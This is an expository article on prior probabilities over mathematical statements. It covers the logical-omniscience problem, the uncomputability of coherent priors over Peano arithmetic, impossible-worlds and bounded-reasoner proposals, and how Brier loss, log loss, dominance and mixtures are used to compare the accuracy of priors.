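# Prior Probabilities over Logical and Mathematical Possibilities, and Their Accuracy

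## Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt about mathematics

Prior probabilities over mathematical possibilities are the degrees of confidence that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Take the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. Nobody has the computing power to work that digit out, and most people who consider the claim give it a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from this example and points out how odd the answer is. The digit is fixed rather than random, and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π. Even so, one in ten seems right, and nine in ten would seem to be a mistake.

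Mathematicians often make estimates of this sort. The prime number theorem suggests that a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. If someone then notices that N is odd, the estimate doubles to about 1 in 115. The fact that N is odd is a small piece of logical evidence, which is information that comes from calculation or proof rather than from observing the physical world.

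Probability theory looks like the obvious tool for keeping such estimates in order. In its standard form it forbids all of them.

### The axioms, applied to a digit of π

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. The example throughout is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. A sentence is a statement of the language with no free variables, so it is true or false in any given structure. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a program can check whether a list is a proof. A sentence with a proof is a theorem, and a sentence whose negation has a proof is refutable. Calculations can be coded as numbers, so "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" translates into a sentence D in the language of PA.

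A prior P assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state the probability axioms relative to PA as follows:

1. If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A prior that obeys both is coherent with respect to PA. What it must do with the digit takes three lines:

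- The calculation of the digit comes to an end, and PA proves the result of every calculation that does, so PA proves either D or not-D.
- If PA proves D, then P(D) = 1 by axiom 1.
- If PA proves not-D, then P(not-D) = 1 by axiom 1; the two axioms together give P(D) + P(not-D) = 1; so P(D) = 0.

One in ten is not available.

The result does not depend on assuming, as axiom 1 does, that provable sentences have probability 1. Yuan derives it from weaker-looking axioms: a trivial truth gets probability 1, logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of PA. Any proof of D uses finitely many of them; let A be their conjunction, so that P(A) = 1. Since A implies D, the sentence "A and D" is equivalent to A and also has probability 1. P(D) cannot be smaller than P(A and D), so P(D) = 1. The key assumption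 is that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show how absurd this is with the example of the 87,653rd digit. If that digit is a 7, then 1+1=2 implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience: giving probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one accepts.

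Doubting the axioms does not help much. A reasoner who puts only 0.9 on A must still put at least 0.9 on D if A implies D, and at most 0.1 on D if A implies the negation of D. The probability of D must therefore still be high or low depending on what the digit is, which no human is in a position to know.

Another way out is to exclude D from the sentences the prior covers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi tries this in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), with a prior that covers only what is easy to deduce from the axioms and known results. The prior would then give D no probability of its own, only a lower bound from covered sentences that imply D and an upper bound from covered sentences that D implies. But every covered sentence has probability 0 or 1, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, and Shalizi concludes that the approach is of little use.

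### Why learning a theorem changes nothing

Bayesian reasoners revise their probabilities by conditioning. When they learn T, they replace P(D) with P(D and T)/P(T). If T is a theorem, a coherent prior already has P(T) = 1. Then P(D and not-T) = 0, so P(D and T) = P(D), and the division leaves P(D) unchanged. Learning a theorem therefore never changes any of a coherent reasoner's probabilities.

A person, by contrast, can doubt a mathematical result and become more confident in it. In a comment under Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who derives a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this test. By Bayes'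 theorem, the probability that the formula is right is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

That reasoning is sensible and uses ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, but no coherent prior contains the probabilities it starts from. A few lines of algebra settle whether the formula passes the test, so a coherent reasoner would have given that sentence probability 1 or 0 before the friend spoke. The same goes for the sentence that the formula is correct. Only someone who has not yet done the algebra could assign 0.5 and 0.1.

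### Calculations, conjectures and undecided sentences

How badly coherence fails depends on why the mathematical question is open.

Sometimes a long calculation would settle the question, as with the digit of π or whether a huge number is prime. The text of an encrypted message is another example, since an eavesdropper could find it by trying every key, but this would take longer than the age of the universe. The reasoner has a procedure and knows that it ends. Ordinary probability is no help here, because the only coherent values are 0 and 1, and finding out which one applies requires the calculation that the reasoner wanted to avoid.

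Nobody knows whether a conjecture has a proof or a refutation until one is found. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a finite check can confirm a counterexample, so PA refutes it. If it is true, PA may or may not prove it. A coherent prior must therefore assign it 0 if it is false and 1 if it is provable, and can assign it another value only if it is true and unprovable. A mathematician who assigns it 0.95 is coherent only if PA cannot settle it, but does not mean the 0.95 as a claim that PA cannot settle it.

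Mathematicians become more or less confident in unproved conjectures for reasons they regard as good. The topologist John Morgan, quoted by Corfield, says that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture and found independent evidence for the broader one. After that, most of them believed it. Grigori Perelman later proved the Poincaré conjecture, so relative to the usual axioms of set theory, a coherent prior gave it probability 1 all along, and Thurston's evidence could not have raised that. Garrabrant and colleagues raise a similar question about the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes differ by 2. They were tempted to believe it more after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, but coherence doesn't determine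 how much more.

The remaining possibility is that the axioms leave the sentence undecided. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes, including the one expressing PA's consistency. Ordinary probability can handle these because, as Yuan explains, a coherent prior amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA, the structures in which all its axioms are true. An undecided sentence is true in some models and false in others, so it can have any probability between 0 and 1. A reasoner can also learn by conditioning on such sentences. Accepting that PA is consistent, for example, rules out the models in which it is not, which may change the probabilities of other undecided sentences. But the evidence has to come from outside PA. As *Bayesianism in Math* stresses, theorems already have probability 1, so conditioning on them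 doesn't change the probabilities of undecided sentences.

So the standard theory can represent uncertainty about sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove, but not about sentences that more proving or calculating would settle.

### No program can comply

A machine with enough time could meet the ideal of coherence for the digit of π alone, since some program computes that digit, but not for all the sentences of PA together.

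A prior is computable if a program can give its value for any sentence to any requested precision. The obstacle is what logicians call recursive inseparability ("recursive" is an older word for computable). No program that always halts can output yes for every theorem of PA and no for every refutable sentence, even if it may output anything on the undecided sentences.

The proof uses self-reference. Suppose there were such a sorting program. Then one could write another program, Contrary, that contains its own description (a standard construction allows this) and runs the sorter on the sentence "Contrary outputs 1". Contrary then outputs 0 if the sorter answers yes, and 1 if it answers no. Since the sorter always halts, Contrary does too, and PA proves what its output is. So if the sorter answers yes, PA refutes the sentence, and if the sorter answers no, PA proves it. Either way, the sorter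 is wrong about a sentence that PA decides (assuming, as everyone here does, that PA is consistent).

A computable coherent prior would give us such a sorter. The sorter would compute P(A) to within one quarter and output yes if the result is above one half. Theorems would get at least three quarters, and refutable sentences at most one quarter. Therefore, no prior is both coherent with respect to PA and computable. Mercier and colleagues prove the same result in a different way, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) states it for any sufficiently rich theory.

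A coherent prior can meet a weaker condition called limit-computability, which means that a program's estimates converge to the prior's values but never show how close they are. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent priors of this sort but are scathing about their use to finite reasoners. They note that statisticians also rely on methods guaranteed only in the long run, but statisticians usually know something about how fast the error shrinks, and here there is no such rate. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) gives an example in which a program approximates a coherent prior while giving a theorem any probability at all until it finds the proof, then switches to 1. If the theorem is about the result of a calculation, the program may not reach a sensible probability until it has run the calculation, which is too late to help someone wondering about the 10^100th digit of π.

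### Who noticed, and what they tried

*Logical Induction* (2016) traces the point that coherence requires logical omniscience back at least to 1950, when I. J. Good made it and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with his theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. In 1967 Hacking responded to Savage's problem by proposing, roughly, that logical relations should constrain a person's probabilities only once the person has worked them out. Some philosophers still defend logical omniscience as a standard for ideal reasoners, if not for actual ones.

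Logicians had meanwhile been developing probabilities for the sentences of a formal language, including Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Gaifman and Marc Snir added the language of arithmetic in 1982, but their priors gave every arithmetical truth probability 1 because they were interested in empirical uncertainty. Hilary Putnam had asked in the 1950s for probabilities that covered a language rich enough for science and that a learning machine could use. The result about PA shows how hard it is to meet both requirements.

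Work on the problem picked up again around 2012. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) listed desirable properties for a prior and proved that priors with all of them exist. The next year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can even approximate such a prior. Demski had already proposed a more modest aim in 2012, an algorithm whose probabilities converge to a coherent prior. *Logical Induction* kept the convergence requirement and added that no efficiently computable betting strategy should be able to exploit the probabilities without limit as they converge.

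Later work had to go beyond Hacking's proposal because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, all proposals of its kind leave a gap. Suspending a logical constraint until someone has proved it allows a probability of one in ten for the digit of π, but it equally allows nine in ten. A usable theory must also specify which worlds the prior ranges over, where a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence and some worlds must now contain the wrong digit. It must also specify how much weight each world has before any proof is in, and how a reasoner should revise those weights when a proof or calculation arrives.

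## Which worlds the prior ranges over

A prior that gives the 10^100th digit of π a one in ten chance of being 7 must range over worlds in which that digit differs. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds that make it true. Whoever builds the prior chooses which worlds to admit, and admitting fewer worlds builds more knowledge into the prior. If no admitted world makes A true and B false, the prior must give B at least as much probability as A, whether or not the reasoner can see why.

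The main choices form a ladder, with the strictest at the top.

| Admitted worlds | What the reasoner must already know | What it can doubt | Can a program check whether some admitted world makes a given finite list of sentences true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about the standard natural numbers | Every arithmetical truth | Nothing in arithmetic | No |
| Complete, consistent extensions of PA | Every theorem of PA | Sentences that PA leaves undecided | No, but it can eventually expose any list that fails |
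| Propositionally consistent assignments | Every truth-table tautology | Anything that turns on the meaning of "every" or "some" | Yes, though the time may grow exponentially |
| Assignments the reasoner has not ruled out | Only what it has worked out | Everything else | Yes, by looking up what the reasoner has ruled out |

The laws of probability can be adapted to most of these spaces. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, state them for any entailment relation. A sentence that entails everything gets probability 0, and a sentence that everything entails gets 1. If A entails B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Finally, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). Each of the top three spaces has its own entailment relation. In the bottom space, even the last law can fail, because its worlds need not follow the usual rules for "and" and "or".

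### Worlds that obey the axioms of arithmetic

The standard natural numbers are only 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every arithmetical sentence is either true or false of them, so they determine a single world, and a prior restricted to that world gives each of these sentences probability 0 or 1. Such a prior can express uncertainty only if the language also has non-arithmetical vocabulary, such as a predicate for the results of an experiment. No program can list exactly the true arithmetical sentences, let alone decide for every arithmetical sentence whether it is true.

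The next space contains every complete and consistent set of sentences that extends PA. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, in some of these worlds all of PA's axioms are true and so is "PA is inconsistent". Such a world describes a structure with extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers, one of which satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof that 0 = 1. Similarly, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, the conjecture is false in some world, where every counterexample is one of the extra elements.

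A program can search for a contradiction between PA and a given list of sentences. It will find one if one exists, and otherwise it will run forever. An ordinary coherent prior ranges only over worlds that are consistent with PA, so these worlds all agree on the digit of π.

### Truth tables, and Garber's extra sentences

A propositionally consistent world has to obey only the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if". It doesn't have to obey PA. Sentences that can't be split at those four words are units, each of which can be true or false. "Every number is even" can therefore be true in a world where "7 is even" is false, because truth tables have no rule for "every".

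The digit can now differ between worlds, but some worlds give it several values at once, or none. Truth tables do not connect the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on, so a propositionally consistent prior can give each of them a probability of 0.9. The ten probabilities have to add up to 1 only after the reasoner accepts the easy theorem that exactly one of the sentences is true and removes the worlds that violate it. Equal weights then give each sentence a probability of one in ten.

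The philosopher Daniel Garber used a version of this space in 1983 to answer an objection to Bayesian accounts of science. Clark Glymour had pointed out that scientists often support new theories with facts they already know. In 1915, for example, Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century. If E is the anomaly and T is the theory, then P(E) = 1 and conditioning on E leaves P(T) unchanged. Old evidence therefore seems unable to support a new theory.

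Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, attributes the problem of old evidence to the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident in his theory when he discovered that it accounted for evidence he already had, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have known this all along. Garber also thinks it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational when ignorance of facts is not. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

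Garber's solution restricts the prior to the sentences relevant to the problem and adds new ones of the form "T entails E". The new sentences are treated as atomic, so truth tables don't determine whether they are true, and the reasoner can learn them by ordinary conditioning. Suppose E is certain, and call the new sentence L. Let the worlds where T and L are both true have weight 0.2, those with only T true 0.1, those with only L true 0.2, and those with neither true 0.5. The probability of T is then 0.3. Learning L leaves worlds with a total weight of 0.4, and T is true in half of that weight, so its probability rises to 0.5.

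Other weights can have the opposite effect. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the same order, the probability of T again starts at 0.3 but falls to 0.25. Adding L makes logical learning possible, but the weights determine what the reasoner learns.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves Glymour's problem. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* argues that Garber-style approaches cannot solve it and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. In 2015 Hartmann and Fitelson, and separately Sprenger, proposed more general versions in which the theory can explain the old evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or under-motivated.

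In 1985, Ellery Eells raised a problem that is more serious for a prior over mathematics. Garber's restricted language still contains every sentence that can be built from its sentences using "and", "or" and "not". Some of these are tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise, and the prior must give them all probability 1.

### A colouring problem

Until 2016, nobody knew whether every whole number from 1 to 7,825 could be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek then used a computer to show that this is impossible, although it can be done for the numbers up to 7,824. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

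This is a satisfiability problem, which means the question is whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's units makes the formula true. The units here are the sentences "1 is red", "2 is red" and so on. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has a condition that its members are neither all red nor all blue, and F is the conjunction of these conditions. F is true in exactly those rows of the truth table that describe a suitable colouring. There are no such rows, so not-F is a tautology and every propositionally consistent prior gives it probability 1.

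A mathematician in 2015 had good reason to be unsure about not-F, but propositional consistency already ruled out that uncertainty. In principle, a program could have checked all the colourings, but there are 2^7,825 of them, a number with 2,356 digits. No known method solves all satisfiability problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The mathematician could avoid the rule by writing the question in the language of arithmetic, as "some number is the code of a suitable colouring". Because this sentence begins with "some", it counts as a unit and can have a probability of one half. But whether doubt is reasonable should not depend on notation. Propositional consistency is convenient because a program can check it, but it does not separate what a limited reasoner can know from what it can't.

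Gaifman's 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, restricts the prior differently. The prior covers a finite set of sentences, and the reasoner has to respect only the logical relations it can establish with limited resources. This requires consistency only among the beliefs the reasoner actually holds, not among all their consequences. The digit of π can therefore keep its probability of one in ten for as long as the reasoner can't calculate it.

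The drawback is that such probabilities hold only relative to the stock of sentences and the reasoner's resources. With more of either, the reasoner may find a proof that forces it to revise them. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives the exact conditions under which a reasoner can extend its probabilities for a finite list of sentences to a suitable prior over the whole language. No extension that is coherent with PA can keep the digit's probability at one in ten, so Gaifman's reasoner can only be locally consistent.

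### Personal possibility and impossible worlds

Hacking's 1967 proposal makes the weakest logical demands. He calls a sentence personally possible for someone if that person does not know it to be false. A personally entails B if "A and not-B" is not personally possible, and only personal entailments constrain the person's probabilities. Hacking deliberately did not require people to draw even simple conclusions, so someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B. He thought any such requirement would lead back to requiring something close to divine knowledge.

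This seems to excuse people from reasoning altogether. Hacking answers with the Dutch book argument, which says that a person with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He grants that nobody is at fault for losing to a logically omniscient bookmaker, but suggests that people are at fault if they lose to a bookmaker who knows no more logic than they do. Eells replied that such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence that the bettor has missed. People would then count as rational even if they held obvious contradictions, as long as they were unaware of them.

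In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka gave a similar idea a more explicit structure with what he called impossible possible worlds, which look possible to a limited reasoner but are not logically possible. For example, even if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, PA's axioms might all be true in such a world and the conjecture false. Hintikka was writing about belief. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, by Skipper and Bjerring, translates his proposal into probabilities by making a sentence's probability the total weight of the worlds, possible or impossible, in which it is true.

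One objection to letting any assignment of truth values be a world is that a prior over such worlds can give sentences any probabilities at all. For example, A has probability 0.9 and "A or B" only 0.2 if the prior puts weight 0.2 on a world where both sentences are true, 0.7 on one where only A is true, and 0.1 on one where neither is. The same can be done for any finite list of sentences and any desired probabilities. If we draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and pick the world where the true sentences are exactly those whose desired probability is at least that number, each sentence is true with its desired probability.

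Losing this structure weakens the constraints that one belief places on another. If a reasoner is 95% sure of Goldbach's conjecture and its worlds obey PA, it must be at least 95% sure that 10^100 is the sum of two primes. If its worlds are only propositionally consistent, the conjecture can be true in a world where that instance is false, so the 95% implies nothing about 10^100 until the reasoner notices the connection and removes such worlds. Looser requirements on worlds make beliefs attainable for a limited reasoner but less informative. The choice of worlds also affects arguments about accuracy, which compare how accurate probabilities are across the admitted worlds.

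### Weaker logics and obvious steps

One reply to the objection is to make impossible worlds obey a weaker logic. Jehle and Weatherson work out the case of intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not-p" as a general law. Their worlds are stages of information that can develop into later stages. Suppose a stage with weight 0.4 makes p true, while a stage with weight 0.6 leaves p open and can develop into one that makes p true or one that makes not-p true. Only the first stage makes "p or not-p" true, so that sentence has probability 0.4, although the four axioms still hold.

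This approach also covers a reasoner who is unsure which logic is correct. If the reasoner mixes a classical prior with an intuitionistic one that is not classical, the mixture obeys the intuitionistic axioms. A reasoner who is 95% confident in classical logic must give "p or not-p" a probability of at least 0.95.

So weaker worlds can have plenty of structure. But, as Skipper and Bjerring object, the reasoner must now be omniscient about the weaker logic, and people aren't omniscient about that either. For example, intuitionistic arithmetic proves the results of finite calculations just as PA does, so a reasoner who is certain of its axioms must still assign probability 0 or 1 to each possible value of the digit of π. People are unsure of the digit because they have not done the calculation, and changing the logic does not help with that.

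Another reply is to require worlds to respect only inferences that are obvious to anyone. Skipper and Bjerring show that this requirement brings back full logical omniscience. Suppose B follows from A by a long proof in which each step is obvious, but A is true and B is false in some world. Then at some step of the proof, the premises are true in that world and the conclusion is not. A world that respects every obvious step must therefore respect every such proof, however long.

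### Counting inference steps

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that no restriction on worlds will produce a reasoner who is competent but not omniscient. They admit arbitrary impossible worlds and define competence by what the reasoner can go on to infer. The reasoner can apply up to n rules from a set of inference rules. Reasoning adds conclusions to its impossible worlds without changing the weight of any world.

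Suppose one world with weight 0.7 contains A and "if A then B", and another with weight 0.3 contains only "if A then B". Neither contains B, so B has probability 0. One inference adds B to the first world and raises B's probability to 0.7. More generally, Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, the reasoner can, by reasoning, become at least as confident in B as it was in A. It can also become certain of any sentence that it can prove from no premises in n steps.

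A reasoner with a complete set of rules and no limit on steps is logically omniscient. A limit of n steps prevents this, because even if B follows from A in n steps and C follows from B in n steps, C may be more than n steps away from A. If n = 0, the reasoner can infer nothing.

An impossible world can contain the sentences A and B without containing their conjunction, "A and B", so P(A and B)/P(B) is no longer a sensible definition of the probability of A given B. Skipper and Bjerring instead define it as the weight of the worlds that contain both sentences divided by the weight of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

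Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what a reasoner can infer but not what it should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, a theory of their abilities at least shows which inferences they are not rationally required to make. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which inferences to make, since someone who made every inference they could would fill their mind with trivialities.

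That second reply is reasonable, but counting steps is a poor measure of ability. The number n limits the length of a derivation but doesn't account for the work of finding it. In the encrypted message example, checking the right key takes few steps, while finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. A reasoner with enough steps to check one key would still count as able to become certain of the message.

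The theory also leaves the reasoner's starting probabilities unspecified, the same gap that Garrabrant and colleagues found in proposals like Hacking's. *Logical Induction* also uses one of the more permissive sets of worlds. Such sets constrain probabilities so little that a prior needs some further standard, such as the paper's condition on betting strategies.

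## How the accuracy of a prior is measured and compared

One standard for a prior is accuracy, which means giving high probabilities to true sentences and low probabilities to false ones. To compare the accuracy of two priors, one needs a loss, which is a rule that turns a probability and a truth value into a penalty. Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, and I. J. Good proposed another in 1952.

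Brier loss is the squared difference between the probability a prior gives a sentence and the sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior gave to what turned out true. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits.

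| Probability given to what turned out true | Brier loss | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 9.97 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. Brier loss never exceeds 1, while log loss can be arbitrarily large. A prior that gives probability 0 to even one true sentence has infinite log loss, however well it does on the others.

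### Why each prior looks best from the inside

Measuring inaccuracy by the absolute difference between probability and truth value, rather than by its square, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.1 to the sentence that a particular digit of π is 7, and may report any number r from 0 to 1. The expected difference is 0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r, or 0.1 + 0.8r, which is smallest when r = 0, so the reasoner expects to score best by claiming certainty that the digit is not 7.

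Brier loss removes this incentive. If the reasoner's probability is q and the report is r, the expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the report, and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q, so reporting one's actual probability gives a lower expected loss than reporting anything else. A loss with this property is called strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper.

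Strict propriety is desirable for eliciting honest forecasts, but it makes priors awkward to compare, because each prior has the lowest expected loss when the expectation is calculated with its own probabilities. For example, prior A might give probability 0.1 to each sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is 7", and prior B might give each 0.5. A's Brier loss is 0.81 if the sentence is true and 0.01 if it is false, while B's is 0.25 either way. The expected loss per sentence is therefore 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B when calculated with A's probabilities, but 0.41 for A and 0.25 for B when calculated with B's.

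| Probabilities used to take the expectation | Expected Brier loss of A | Expected Brier loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Those of A | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Those of B | 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 | 0.25 |

If one reasoner holds prior A and another holds prior B, each expects their own prior to be more accurate, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

Expected accuracy across worlds therefore cannot rank priors until someone assigns weights to the worlds. If those weights make each digit sentence true with probability w, A's expected Brier loss is 0.01 + 0.8w, which is lower than B's when w is below 0.3 and higher when w is above 0.3. But a weighting of worlds is itself a prior, and anyone who uses their own prior as the weighting will find that it has the lowest expected loss.

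### How large the gap is

Each reasoner expects the rival prior's Brier loss to be 0.16 higher than their own, which is the squared distance between the two priors' probabilities, 0.1 and 0.5. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the expected gap in Brier loss always equals this squared distance.

For log loss the gap is a quantity from information theory called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let P and Q be priors over a finite list of worlds. With P supplying the weights, the expected log loss of Q is the sum of −P(w) log Q(w) over all worlds w, and that of P is the sum of −P(w) log P(w). Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves

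D(P‖Q) = sum over worlds w of P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)].

The expected extra log loss from using Q instead of P, calculated under P, is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, which is what it means for log loss to be strictly proper. It is infinite if Q assigns probability 0 to a world that has positive probability under P. It is also asymmetric. A reasoner with prior A expects B to have an extra 0.53 bits of loss per digit sentence, while a reasoner with prior B expects A to have an extra 0.74 bits. The second figure is larger because B assigns substantial probability to the case in which A is confidently wrong.

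### Comparisons that do not let a prior judge itself

One way to avoid choosing weights is to compare losses in each world separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls this test Dominance and distinguishes it from the test of highest expected value. A prior accuracy-dominates a rival if its loss is lower in every admitted world. For one digit sentence, neither prior dominates, since A has the lower loss if the sentence is false and B if it is true. Over the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", A's total Brier loss is 0.9 and B's is 2.5 in every world where exactly one sentence is true, so A dominates B if the reasoner admits only those worlds.

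Another approach compares priors by their worst-case regret, where a prior's regret relative to a rival is the amount by which its loss exceeds the rival's. A's regret relative to B is at most 0.56 per digit sentence, reached when the sentence is true, and B's regret relative to A is at most 0.24, reached when the sentence is false. B does better on this test because its maximum regret is lower, even though it is a poor prior for digits. This happens because the test gives full weight to the possibility that every digit of π is 7.

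Worst-case regret also becomes useless when there are too many rivals. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) considers the set of all computable predictors. Whatever the answers to a finite list of questions turn out to be, some predictor in this set got them all right, so the largest regret equals the total loss of the predictor being assessed. He therefore looks for a separate bound for each rival, which can be looser for some rivals than for others but must hold whatever the answers are.

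One can also score both priors on the actual truths of mathematics, ignoring merely possible worlds. The first 100 decimals of π contain eight 7s. On these decimals, A's average Brier loss is 0.074 and B's is 0.25, while their total log losses are about 40.6 and 100 bits. These scores are strong evidence that A is better for digits of π, but they don't prove that A stays ahead forever, because nobody has proved that 7 keeps appearing about one time in ten.

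Such a score also depends on the list of sentences. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. For example, no square number ends in 7, so a prior can achieve zero loss on "the square of n ends in 7" even if it does poorly on sentences about π. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper.

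Finally, one can state a probability distribution over problems and rank priors by their average loss under it. This makes the weighting of the problems explicit, and the ranking is relative to that distribution.

### When proper losses disagree

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. For example, on a long list of sentences of which 28% are true, prior A does better than prior B on average Brier loss (0.234 against 0.25) but worse on average log loss (1.04 bits against 1 bit).

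A result by the statistician Mark Schervish connects Brier loss and log loss to the losses from decisions. A mathematician deciding whether to rely on an unproved sentence, for example, loses q if she relies on it and it is false, and 1 − q if she doesn't and it is true. The sensible policy is to rely on the sentence when its probability exceeds q. Averaging the resulting loss over all values of q between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each, gives half the Brier loss. Using weights proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which are larger near 0 and 1, gives log loss.

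A and B lead to different decisions only when q is between 0.1 and 0.5, where a mathematician with prior B relies on the sentences and one with prior A does not. If 28% of the sentences are true, relying on them is better when q is below 0.28, so B does better between 0.1 and 0.28, and A does better between 0.28 and 0.5. Weighting all values of q equally favours A, but log loss puts enough extra weight on low values to favour B.

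The right loss depends on the purpose. Brier loss suits someone who expects to make decisions with many different probability thresholds, while log loss suits someone who cares about the difference between probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Log loss also has a mathematical advantage when a reasoner answers many questions in a row.

### Multiplicative dominance

Suppose a reasoner considers sentences in a fixed order. It gives each sentence a probability, learns whether the sentence is true, and conditions on the answer before considering the next. Let x be the list of answers so far. By the definition of conditional probability, the product of the probabilities the reasoner gave to these answers is P(x), the prior probability of the whole list. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total log loss is −log P(x).

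Prior P multiplicatively dominates prior Q if there is a fixed number c above 0 such that P(E) is at least c × Q(E) for every event E. In particular, P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every list of answers x. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + log(1/c).

P's total log loss therefore exceeds Q's by at most log(1/c), in any world and after any number n of sentences. The average excess per sentence is at most log(1/c)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

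Neither A nor B dominates the other in this sense. If the digits are independent under both priors, n false digit sentences in a row have probability 0.9ⁿ under A and 0.5ⁿ under B. The ratio of B to A shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. For n true sentences in a row, the ratio of A to B also shrinks towards zero.

### Mixtures

A weighted mixture M avoids this danger. It gives each prior Qᵢ in a list a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and M(E) is the sum of wᵢ × Qᵢ(E). Every term in the sum is at least zero, so M(E) is at least wᵢ × Qᵢ(E) for each i. M therefore dominates each Qᵢ with c = wᵢ, and its total log loss exceeds that of Qᵢ by at most log(1/wᵢ). For a prior with weight 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1024.

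An equal mixture of A and B gives the first digit sentence a probability of 0.3. Each time a digit turns out not to be 7, conditioning multiplies the weight of A relative to B by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. None of the first ten decimals of π is 7, so after them A outweighs B by about 357 to 1, and the mixture gives the next digit sentence a probability of about 0.101. Over the first 100 decimals, the mixture's total log loss is 41.6 bits, 1 bit more than A's.

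Suppose B is instead a program that calculates the digits of π and gives each correct answer probability 1. It has weight 1/1024, and A has the rest. The program's own log loss is zero, so the mixture's total log loss on the digit sentences cannot exceed 10 bits, however many are scored. A's log loss alone is four times that after 100 decimals.

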